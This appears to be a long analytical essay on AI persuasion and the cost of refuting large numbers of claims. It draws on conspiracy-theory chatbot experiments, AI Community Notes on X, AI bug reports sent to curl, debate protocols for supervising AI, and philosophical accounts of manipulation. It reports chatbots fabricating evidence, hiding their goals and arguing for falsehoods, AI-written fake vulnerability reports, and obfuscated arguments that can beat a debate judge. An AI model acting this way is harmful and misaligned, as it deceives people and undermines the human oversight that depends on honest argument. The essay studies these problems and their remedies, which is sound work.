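The accurate version lost most of its persuasiveness even though it made almost as many checkable claims, about 12.0 per conversation in the third experiment compared with 12.6 in the second. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that false claims persuade no better than true ones, but the topics may explain the difference. Many true claims support almost any mainstream policy, so a chatbot can easily replace a false one. The conspiracy theories were nearly all false, so a chatbot that has to be accurate has little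 good evidence to offer that, for example, the moon landings were faked.

The comparison is weaker than a single randomised experiment would be, because the researchers recruited a separate sample for each version. The people in the third experiment were 48 years old on average, 11 years younger than those in the second. The researchers also did not register their plans for the third experiment in advance, so they call its results exploratory.

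An accuracy rule also doesn't stop a chatbot from misleading people with true claims. In the third experiment, the chatbot raised belief by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. It could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, and a fact-checker who looked at its claims one by one would find little to object to.

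The fourth experiment tested models that were among the most advanced at the time, again with permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told them to argue for the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
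| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a company can evidently build such a restriction into a model. A restriction placed only in the instructions gives no protection against a campaign that writes its own instructions. The other three companies either had not built in a restriction or had built one that didn't work.

### What a cap on claims would cost

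The most direct remedy would be to limit how many claims a chatbot can make, or how much it can write. Slowing AI down and shortening its messages made it about four points less persuasive in the contest against debaters, but people also felt they had learned less.

The more accurate a chatbot is, the more true claims a cap removes for each false one. The chatbots with the most persuasive settings in the 2025 study averaged about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation. If a cap of five claims left their accuracy unchanged, it would remove about five false claims and 12 true ones, which might be worthwhile. But if a chatbot made 37 claims and 95.7% of them were accurate, the same cap would remove one or two false claims and about 31 true ones.

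A strict cap on claims would most harm people who want detail. A patient who asks about a drug's side effects needs the whole list, and someone deciding how to vote on a complicated measure may want to know what each clause does. The cap could also make a persuasive chatbot more one-sided, since it would presumably drop qualifications and opposing evidence before its best points.

A chatbot that can't use many facts can still persuade in other ways. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues barred a chatbot from using evidence or reasoning. It told a person who believed the moon landings were faked that the theory was like a thrilling book or film, and the person's confidence in the theory fell from 83 to 39. Another chatbot message asked someone who believed 9/11 was an inside job to imagine the heartache of families that day, and that person's belief didn't change. On average, such appeals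 worked much less well than facts, but a cap on facts that pushed chatbots towards them would give people less to check without giving them any more reason to agree.

A cap that the user can lift would avoid much of this drawback. The chatbot could begin with its three strongest claims and the best objection to them, and give more only when asked. People who wanted all 37 claims could get them at their own pace and ask about each one before hearing the next. A persuasive chatbot could get around the cap by ending every message with an offer of more evidence, so the rule would have to cover those offers too.

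## Does AI make refutation cheaper too?

AI makes claims easier to check as well as to make. So far, it has mainly made evidence easier to find. People still have to spend time deciding what the evidence means and getting others to read it, and they are usually not the ones making the claims.

In the earlier example of a debate, a speaker made 60 claims, and an opponent with 15 minutes to reply answered seven of them at two minutes each. Suppose the two now argue in writing and both use AI:

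| Case | Claims made | Minutes per answer | Answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 2 | 7 | 53 |
| Claims and answers both ten times faster | 600 | 0.2 | 75 | 525 |
| Claims ten times faster, research instant | 600 | 0.5 | 30 | 570 |

In the second case, the opponent still answers about an eighth of the claims, but ten times as many go unanswered. The third case assumes the opponent used to spend a minute and a half of every two minutes on research and the other half minute explaining the result. The research now takes no time, but the opponent answers only 5% of the claims because explaining takes as long as before.

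### Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named. The effect was about as large two months later. By contrast, the chatbots that argued for British policies in 2025 lost more than half their effect within a month.

Costello and colleagues suggest that AI has an advantage here because it can draw on information about almost any subject. Even a well-informed person knows only a small fraction of the evidence against the theories believers might bring up, and would have to look up the rest. Their 2026 experiments support this, since the chatbot lost about two-thirds of its effect when it could not use evidence or reasoning.

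The second of those experiments, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, shows how little human work a refutation now needs. Belief in a theory fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after a conversation about it, and by 1.4 points after one about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Among people who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Even the single tailored message mentioned earlier had most of the effect of a conversation.

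The researchers also had a model rate the chatbot's opening messages in the first experiment on 16 persuasive strategies. Belief fell further when the message relied more on evidence and rebuttal, or on sources and experts. Building rapport and telling stories made no clear difference. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, but participants who had changed their minds also mostly mentioned facts and logic when asked what had persuaded them.

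AI gives the same help to people who spread conspiracy theories. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4o without safeguards was about as good at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. Each took one conversation, so making the false case and refuting it took about the same effort. That is much better than Brandolini's estimate that refutation takes ten times the effort, provided that someone sets up the second conversation and the believer takes part.

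### Corrections on X

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, has let AI programs write notes since September 2025. Human raters still decide which notes everyone sees.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these programs. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts. The program searched the web and X for evidence, then decided whether to write a note. It wrote none for 29% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 7% because it had too little evidence.

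Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful). The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. These scores don't measure accuracy directly. The closest measure is how often critical raters marked a note as incorrect, and they did so about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human ones (22.6%). But they were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had corrected a joke.

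Even so, X showed only 13% of the AI's notes to everyone, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI's notes had less time to collect ratings and received a median of 22, compared with 51 for the human notes.

Later AI writers have been faster. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who were members of X's Community Notes team, built the largest and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved. When it and another writer both wrote about a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Approved notes per day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no human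 note at all, although people might have written about some of them if the AI hadn't done so first.

Neither study gives the cost of a note, but raters now seem to be the scarce resource on X. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it to everyone, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict have fewer than ten. Miller and colleagues therefore designed their writer to use raters' time sparingly. It skips posts that are unlikely to end up with an approved note, discards most of its drafts, and deletes a published note if the first few ratings are bad enough. Its notes made up 52% of those approved but used only 22% of the ratings.

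X also penalizes AI writers that waste raters' time by limiting how many notes they can submit. A writer's score is its approved notes minus its rejected ones, divided by its total. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, while one that scores 20% may submit 500. A program that floods raters with poor notes therefore soon loses the right to submit many. X doesn't apply a similar limit to the posts that the notes correct.

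### False bug reports, then true ones

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have faced floods of both false and true claims. Phones, cars and televisions contain curl, and anyone can report a security vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that its security team of seven received three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing one took between a few hours and several days.

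Many of the vulnerability reports in 2025 and early 2026 were AI-written nonsense. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one about a function that did not exist. It reported a crash that never happened and included made-up evidence.

LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, lists the remedies he tried. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public worked a little better. The project had been paying rewards for real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in whatever an AI produced. It ended the rewards on 1 February 2026.

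The false reports had almost disappeared by spring. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began, and that many more of the other reports now identified real bugs. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who hoped for easy money, but the AI tools were also getting better.

This gave the maintainers no relief. By May they were getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). For several days in October they got about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. If each report took only four hours to assess, ten a day would keep five people busy full time.

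Stenberg also notes in his slides that better reports take longer to check. The team can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function as soon as someone looks for it. If the bug is real, they have to work out whether an attacker could use it, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared and publish an explanation. AI has made part of this easier, since reports now often come with code that reproduces the problem. But Stenberg finds that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, so the maintainers have to make that judgement.

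A batch of reports from November shows how much work mostly accurate claims can create. The maintainers had signed up for a free scanning service from the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November they received an email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
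| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but the team accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. It had recently raised its standard for what counts as one, so it might have accepted more a year earlier. In the completely wrong report, the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix, and nobody had looked at 23 ordinary bugs in the same delivery.

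The maintainers can't protect themselves by ignoring reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, and that some maintainers also sell support contracts that require them to provide secure releases. Ignoring a report may leave a security hole in billions of devices, which is more serious than the audience a debater may lose by leaving a claim unanswered.

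The curl project has tried to limit its work in other ways. It took no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Curl Project Pauses Bug Reports Amid AI Submission Overload*. In October it limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. Since 26 October it has handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects this to spread the work among more people without reducing it, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

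When Stenberg asked about this on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, and people with the problem were presumably more likely to answer.

His slides also quote a cost estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company has an interest in making such scans look expensive, and the 30 minutes may be an assumption. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

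AI bug reports may still do more good than harm. Stenberg points out that every real report leads to a fix, and curl's release of 14 October dealt with 22 vulnerabilities, according to his *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. But people with AI tools can produce findings much faster than a small team can handle them.

### Errors that nobody can find

A bug report at least identifies the code that is supposedly wrong, but some arguments contain an error that even an expert critic cannot locate. Making checking easier may not help much against those arguments.

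Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano came across this problem in 2020 while testing debate as a way to supervise AI. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human judge. Each breaks its case into smaller claims, and the opponent picks the one it thinks is wrong. They then argue about that claim in the same way, until they reach one simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge never has to check the whole argument, because the opponent should be able to find the flaw.

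This often failed when human debaters argued about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the error was. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater trying to show that it has no prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater can prove by another method that the number has factors, so at least one of these claims must be false. But anyone who could reliably say which one was false could find the factors by trying different values of X. They doubt that this trick would fool a judge, but they found the arguments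 about physics much harder to tell from honest ones.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. They choose a claim that would be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend it with another claim chosen the same way. After many rounds, they either are defending something true or have collected enough plausible but false assumptions to support almost anything.

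Suppose an argument has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. Neither debater knows which, so the honest one can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. If the judge asks about step 37, both debaters will say it is probably correct.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are right, and a dishonest critic insists that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge hears much the same thing. Checking steps at random helps only slowly. These are the results for a judge who starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one bad step:

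| Steps checked | Chance of finding the bad step, if there is one | Probability that the argument is sound, if the judge finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 90 | 90% | 91% |
| 99 | 99% | 99% |

A Gish gallop with many false claims is much easier to test than the 100-step argument, since a few random checks will probably find a false claim. But the claims in a gallop are mostly separate, so refuting one doesn't refute the others, whereas one bad step invalidates the 100-step argument.

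If AI can check all 100 steps easily and reliably, there is no problem. Barnes and Christiano say that a judge who could check every step this way would not need a debate. But AI also makes it easy to write an argument with a million steps, and easier checking doesn't help with a step that nobody can check in a reasonable time, such as the claim about factors below X.

### Making the arguer find the mistake

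*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick a claim whose estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that claim next. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

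In the flawed 100-step argument, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right and still claim that one of them is wrong. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't show that any of these estimates is too low, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation. In this setting, refuting a false argument would no longer take far more computation than making it.

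The drawback is that a correct argument can also lose. Even if all 100 steps are right, the estimator can put each at 99%. The prover can object that each estimate is one percentage point too low, but human judges can rarely tell 99% from 100%. The difference matters a great deal because the conclusion is certain if every step is, but could be false if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A programmer might meet this requirement by using many overlapping tests to support the claim that some code works, so that the case doesn't depend on any one test. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

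The prover needs only one stable argument for a true answer, but it isn't clear how often one exists. Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters also ended up with long arguments that a single mistake could invalidate, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point to decide in their favour. The protocol would reject arguments like those. That may be acceptable for training an AI, where rejecting a true answer is safer than rewarding a false one, but it would frustrate a scientist with a correct proof.

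### What remains expensive

Even if checking took no effort, someone would still have to read the results. Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and he prefers those in which a person first explains the problem in a short paragraph. The chatbot's brief replies to conspiracy theories showed that shorter refutations can be as effective as longer ones.

People also have to trust the checker. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the chatbot lowered belief by about two points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. It still lowered belief by about 11 points among people with fairly low trust. But some of the people it failed to persuade complained that it was biased. To find out whether it was, they would have had to check its claims themselves, which is the work the chatbot was supposed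 to save them. X leaves the decision to human raters so that users don't have to trust the AI, but it then has to wait for the raters.

The correction still has to reach the people who heard the claim. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had signed up for a paid study without knowing what it was about. In the second experiment, about 95% of those who started the debunking conversation finished the study. Believers who aren't being paid would have to seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them. On X, the note appears under the post itself, but people who scroll past the post before then see only the claim. Half the posts in the largest feed that X supplies to AI writers are already more than three hours old when the writers receive them, and the note then has to collect its ten ratings.

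## Is it manipulation to overwhelm someone with arguments?

Making more claims than anyone can weigh isn't manipulation in itself. On most accounts, it becomes manipulation when the speaker knows the claims are false or hides having left out the other side. Both are harder to notice when there are many claims.

The question is difficult because philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons they can assess for themselves. Someone who overwhelms listeners with arguments can do so using only reasons, or what look like reasons, without threats, flattery or guilt trips. But if nobody can assess that many reasons in the time available, listeners may be hardly better off than if they had received none.

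Three hypothetical speakers each make claims that their listeners can't check as they hear them. A debater makes 60 claims in an hour, knowing that most are false. A chatbot makes 37 true claims for a policy, omits everything against it, and conceals its instructions to persuade. A lecturer makes 60 accurate claims in an hour, including the best objections to their own view. Most people would probably say that the debater manipulates the audience and the lecturer doesn't, but would be less sure about the chatbot.

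### Four accounts of manipulation

Here is how four common accounts of manipulation apply to these speakers:

| What makes an influence manipulative | Debater | Chatbot | Lecturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | No | No | No |
| It is hidden | Only for listeners who miss the errors | Yes | No |
| It aims at a faulty state of mind | Yes | Probably | No |
| It doesn't engage reflection enough | Depends on the pace | Depends on the pace | Depends on the pace |

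The idea that manipulation bypasses reason best fits imaginary cases, such as a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this idea is too narrow, because it would exclude guilt trips and nagging. It would also exclude the debater's false claims, since the audience hears them, thinks about them and draws conclusions. Even people who go by the number of arguments, and arguably don't assess them, are reasoning when they take a long case as a sign of a strong one. They can apply this reasoning to the lecturer as easily as to the debater.

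*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It counts an influence as hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. This fits the chatbot, which conceals its goal. It fits the debater less well, because the audience knows that the debater wants to win and can hear that there are a lot of claims. Only the errors are hidden. On this account, the debater manipulates a listener who misses the errors but not a palaeontologist who spots them all, although both hear the same speech.

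Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that whether someone acts manipulatively shouldn't depend on whether the target sees through it. In one of his examples of open manipulation, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to question her view that she shouldn't have children. In the disclosure experiment described earlier, people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved towards its policy. They may have been manipulated in a similar way, or they may just have found some of its arguments good.

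Robert Noggle's account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential, explains more of the three verdicts. Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. Beliefs should be true, for example, and attention should go to what matters most. The debater is trying to make people believe false things. The chatbot gives people true beliefs, but it draws their attention away from everything on the other side and may leave them far too confident. As in the earlier example of 40 considerations, a listener who mistakes an advocate's list for a random sample is badly overconfident, even if the policy is good.

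Noggle's account has trouble settling whose standards count. His 1996 version uses the manipulator's own, so if Duane Gish believed everything he told his audiences, he did not manipulate them, however wrong he was. Some philosophers prefer objective standards, but these would make an honest lecturer who teaches a mistaken theory a manipulator. A chatbot may have no standards of its own, in which case the relevant ones are presumably those of the people who wrote its instructions.

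The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This seems to describe a flood of claims well, and it allows for degrees. But the debater and the lecturer both give their listeners one minute per claim, so if the pace is what prevents reflection, both are equally manipulative. And a slow speaker who mentions only favourable facts could give people plenty to reflect on and still mislead them. Sunstein could answer that the lecturer appeals to reflection by raising objections. But then the lecturer isn't manipulative because the presentation is fair, and the number of claims hardly matters.

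Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. This gives a better answer about Gish. He picked short objections that take a long time to answer, and an objection can do that whether or not it tells listeners anything about evolution. He could therefore have been manipulating his audiences even if he believed every word. By this definition, the lecturer, who chooses claims because they bear on the question, is not manipulating anyone. The weakness of this account is that outsiders can rarely tell what a speaker cares about, and most advocates presumably care both about winning and about giving good reasons.

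### Leaving out the other side

The chatbot's case is hard to judge because ordinary advocates also select their facts. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) say there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, tries to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable persuasion. In his main example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She withholds some facts about fetal development because they would make Bob wary of her position, and she thinks that reaction would be mistaken. Breakey argues that even if everything she tells Bob is accurate and relevant, she wrongs him by deciding what he gets to weigh without his agreement.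 She also leaves him with a fragile belief, since he may drop it and stop trusting her if he later learns the facts.

One could object that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked further. Breakey replies that Bob had no reason to think he was getting only one side, since persuaders usually present themselves as giving the full picture.

This reply doesn't apply to people who should expect to hear only one side. Breakey therefore exempts open advocates such as lawyers, salespeople and politicians, as long as they don't lie. Gish's omissions in an advertised debate would be acceptable by this standard, but his false claims would not. The chatbots in the 2025 British study don't qualify for the exemption because they were instructed to hide their goal.

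Those chatbots don't quite fit Breakey's definition, which requires the persuader to believe the conclusion. They were assigned their policies at random, so they can hardly have believed in them. But Breakey doesn't say that everything outside his definition is acceptable, and the chatbots probably lacked the sincerity that was Anna's best excuse.

Anna might also say she ran out of time. Breakey accepts that a speaker with only a few minutes can stick to their most important points, but says this excuse is less convincing in a long discussion or a detailed message. The excuse therefore gets weaker as the number of claims goes up, because a speaker who has made 37 points in favour of a policy had room for at least one against it.

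What people expect isn't always clear. A patient expects a doctor to recommend a treatment, but also to mention anything the patient would want to know before agreeing. Breakey thinks a doctor who leaves out such information may be manipulating the patient, even if the doctor considers this ordinary advice. A similar problem arises when a campaign instructs a chatbot to persuade people who normally use it to look things up.

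### Is it bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in a well-known essay. Liars have to keep track of the truth to hide it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true as long as it has the effect they want. Much of what bullshitters say may therefore be true.

This closely describes the 2025 study's reward model, which chose the chatbot's replies by how persuasive they were. A true reply scored higher only if its truth made it more persuasive.

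Frankfurt was writing about people, and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen describe a way around this by defining a system's intentions by its behaviour or by how developers trained it. On that approach, the selection of replies was indifferent to truth, whatever was going on inside the model.

The system as a whole may still have favored accuracy, because the reward model could choose only among replies the chatbot had already written, and the chatbot's developer may have trained it to be accurate. Selecting replies this way made the Llama models only slightly less accurate.

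One sign of indifference to truth is that a chatbot argues as readily for a false conclusion as for a true one. By this measure, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate in the conspiracy experiments made it only slightly less indifferent, since it still argued for the conspiracy theory in most conversations.

Developers could also train a chatbot directly on whether it persuades people. Jones and Bergen warn that this could exploit weaknesses in epistemic vigilance, the habits that protect people from being misled, in ways the developers don't understand. Such training would not discourage false claims that listeners can't recognise as false, and participants in the 2026 contest recognised hardly any.

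A chatbot can avoid false claims and still be careless in Klenk's sense. If its developers select facts purely because they change minds, the facts may all be true but few may matter to the decision, and checking their accuracy would not reveal this.

### Wearing people out

A flood of claims can do harm even if it persuades nobody. Satta (2024), in *Epistemic Exhaustion and the Retention of Power*, defines epistemic exhaustion as mental fatigue from trying to work out, hold on to or communicate what one believes when circumstances make this especially taxing. He lists the Gish gallop as one cause. Another is "sealioning", or making repeated, unreasonable requests for evidence, often politely. Someone who has seen through many false claims might be too tired to check the next one.

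Satta describes four common responses. People may fall back on whatever their political side says, decide that nobody can know the truth, stop paying attention, or carry on despite being tired. The first three reduce scrutiny of whoever is making the claims. Satta argues that this helps powerful people stay in power, because change usually requires many people to agree on what is wrong, and exhausted people don't have the energy to reach agreement.

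Most accounts of manipulation miss this harm because they focus on what the speaker gets someone to believe or do. Noggle's 2025 extension of his account to pressure may cover part of it. He thinks pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. A person who says "fine, you're right" just to end an argument would be an example. But someone who decides that a question isn't worth the effort may be making a sensible choice. Satta himself advises people to be selective about which arguments they have, and not to argue with strangers or with those who want to win at all costs.

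A long, honest case can be tiring too. Satta distinguishes this from typical epistemic exhaustion by asking why the task is hard. Studying for a difficult exam is not a typical case, because the subject is hard for almost everyone. In typical cases, someone or something has made the task harder than it needs to be. The lecturer's 60 claims would pass this test if the subject really requires that many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that it seems excessive, but not manipulative, to keep offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome.

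Satta supports his argument with examples and people's descriptions of their own fatigue, not with measurements. He also expects exhaustion to build up over many encounters and a long time, so a single conversation with a chatbot would be a poor test. People in the 2026 contest showed no sign of exhaustion. They stayed for about as many turns with the unrestricted AI as with the one that sent short, slow messages, and they enjoyed talking to the unrestricted one more. But they were paid, and they never had to do anything about the claims afterwards.

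### In defence of dense arguments

People who want better public debate often ask for more facts and fewer slogans, and chatbots that make dozens of factual claims provide that. Participants say they learn a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this kind of persuasion could leave citizens better informed.

They argue that this depends on what the conversation replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and some of the AI models in their contest were more accurate than the human persuaders. A voter who would otherwise have seen only a 30-second attack advert might be much better off with 37 mostly accurate claims. If persuasive AI is cheap and widely available, it could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents.

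Luettgau and colleagues found in a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. The conspiracy experiments suggest that long factual conversations can move people towards the truth when the chatbot is arguing for something true.

A rule against making too many arguments would also do the most harm to people with the most evidence. A prosecutor may need 60 pieces of evidence to prove a complicated fraud. If quantity alone counted as manipulation, Gish would have been right to complain about Kenneth Miller's accurate list, and anyone losing an argument could object that the other side had too many reasons.

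Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. People can feel they have learned a lot from false claims as well as true ones, and that feeling doesn't measure what they know. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information" and unable to tell what matters most. The finding by Luettgau and colleagues is stronger because it concerns knowledge, but it doesn't settle what people take away from 37 claims that all support one side. They could know more facts but be worse at judging the policy. A good test would ask them afterwards to give the best arguments on each side and rate their strength.

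In the 2026 contest, 48% of the people who had opposed the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. A defender could say that these people responded to evidence, and a critic could say that the AI overwhelmed them, but the size of the change isn't enough to tell which is right.

Thoroughness seems a strong enough defence to rule out treating volume itself as manipulation. It doesn't excuse false claims or a hidden goal, since a persuader can be thorough without either.

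### Three possible tests

The philosopher Anne Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics, identifying the feature people object to often matters more than defining manipulation. Three questions could help identify that feature in a flood of claims.

**Would the speaker agree to slow down?** Speakers who depend on their listeners not keeping up can be expected to refuse, and the Institute for Creation Research did refuse Eugenie Scott's format of one narrow topic at a time. But honest speakers also have reasons to refuse, since a lecturer with a one-hour slot who slows down has to drop part of the case. The same problem weakens the contest as evidence. At human speed the AI was less persuasive, but it also made fewer claims, so it may have lost good arguments along with any power to overwhelm. A fairer test is whether the speaker would give listeners more time with the same claims.

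One test is whether the persuasive effect would survive if listeners had time to check. The debater fails this test and the lecturer passes. The chatbot would pass if listeners checked only the claims they heard, because those are true, but it might fail if they also looked for what it had left out, so checking has to include omissions. With this addition, the test matches ordinary judgements about all three speakers better than any of the four accounts does. Miller would rightly pass too, because the list would have survived checking.

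The test is hard to apply because somebody has to check the claims. No study described so far gave people a list of claims and a few days to investigate them. The long-term follow-up of the contest can't replace such a study, because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

**Did the speaker disclose the selection?** This question resembles what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", which a method fails if it works only when the other person doesn't know about it. In the disclosure experiment, telling people about the chatbot's goal and instructions removed about half of its effect, so that half seems to have depended on people not knowing. The disclosure didn't identify the facts the chatbot had left out, so a fuller one might have removed more.

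Outsiders can apply this test easily, since they only have to see what the speaker told people. But disclosure makes up only for being selective, since a debater who says they are there to win can still fill an hour with false claims.

### What European law covers

Sunstein has proposed a legal right against manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition would be good enough for that purpose. The European Union already has a narrower rule. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

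The ban doesn't apply to human debaters or lecturers, but an AI could use the same methods. It would most clearly apply to an AI that causes serious harm by making many false claims, such as a chatbot that talks patients out of an effective treatment by citing dozens of invented studies. False claims about politics are less certain to count, because the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) single out harm to health and financial interests. A change of opinion also isn't a decision until the person acts on it, for example by voting or buying something.

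A chatbot that makes only true claims, but chooses them selectively, would probably escape the ban in most cases. A regulator would have to show that the selection was a manipulative technique and that it led to significant harm. Instructions to conceal the chatbot's goal would make the manipulation easier to show, but not the harm. An AI that makes a fair and accurate case should not fall under the ban, however many claims it makes.
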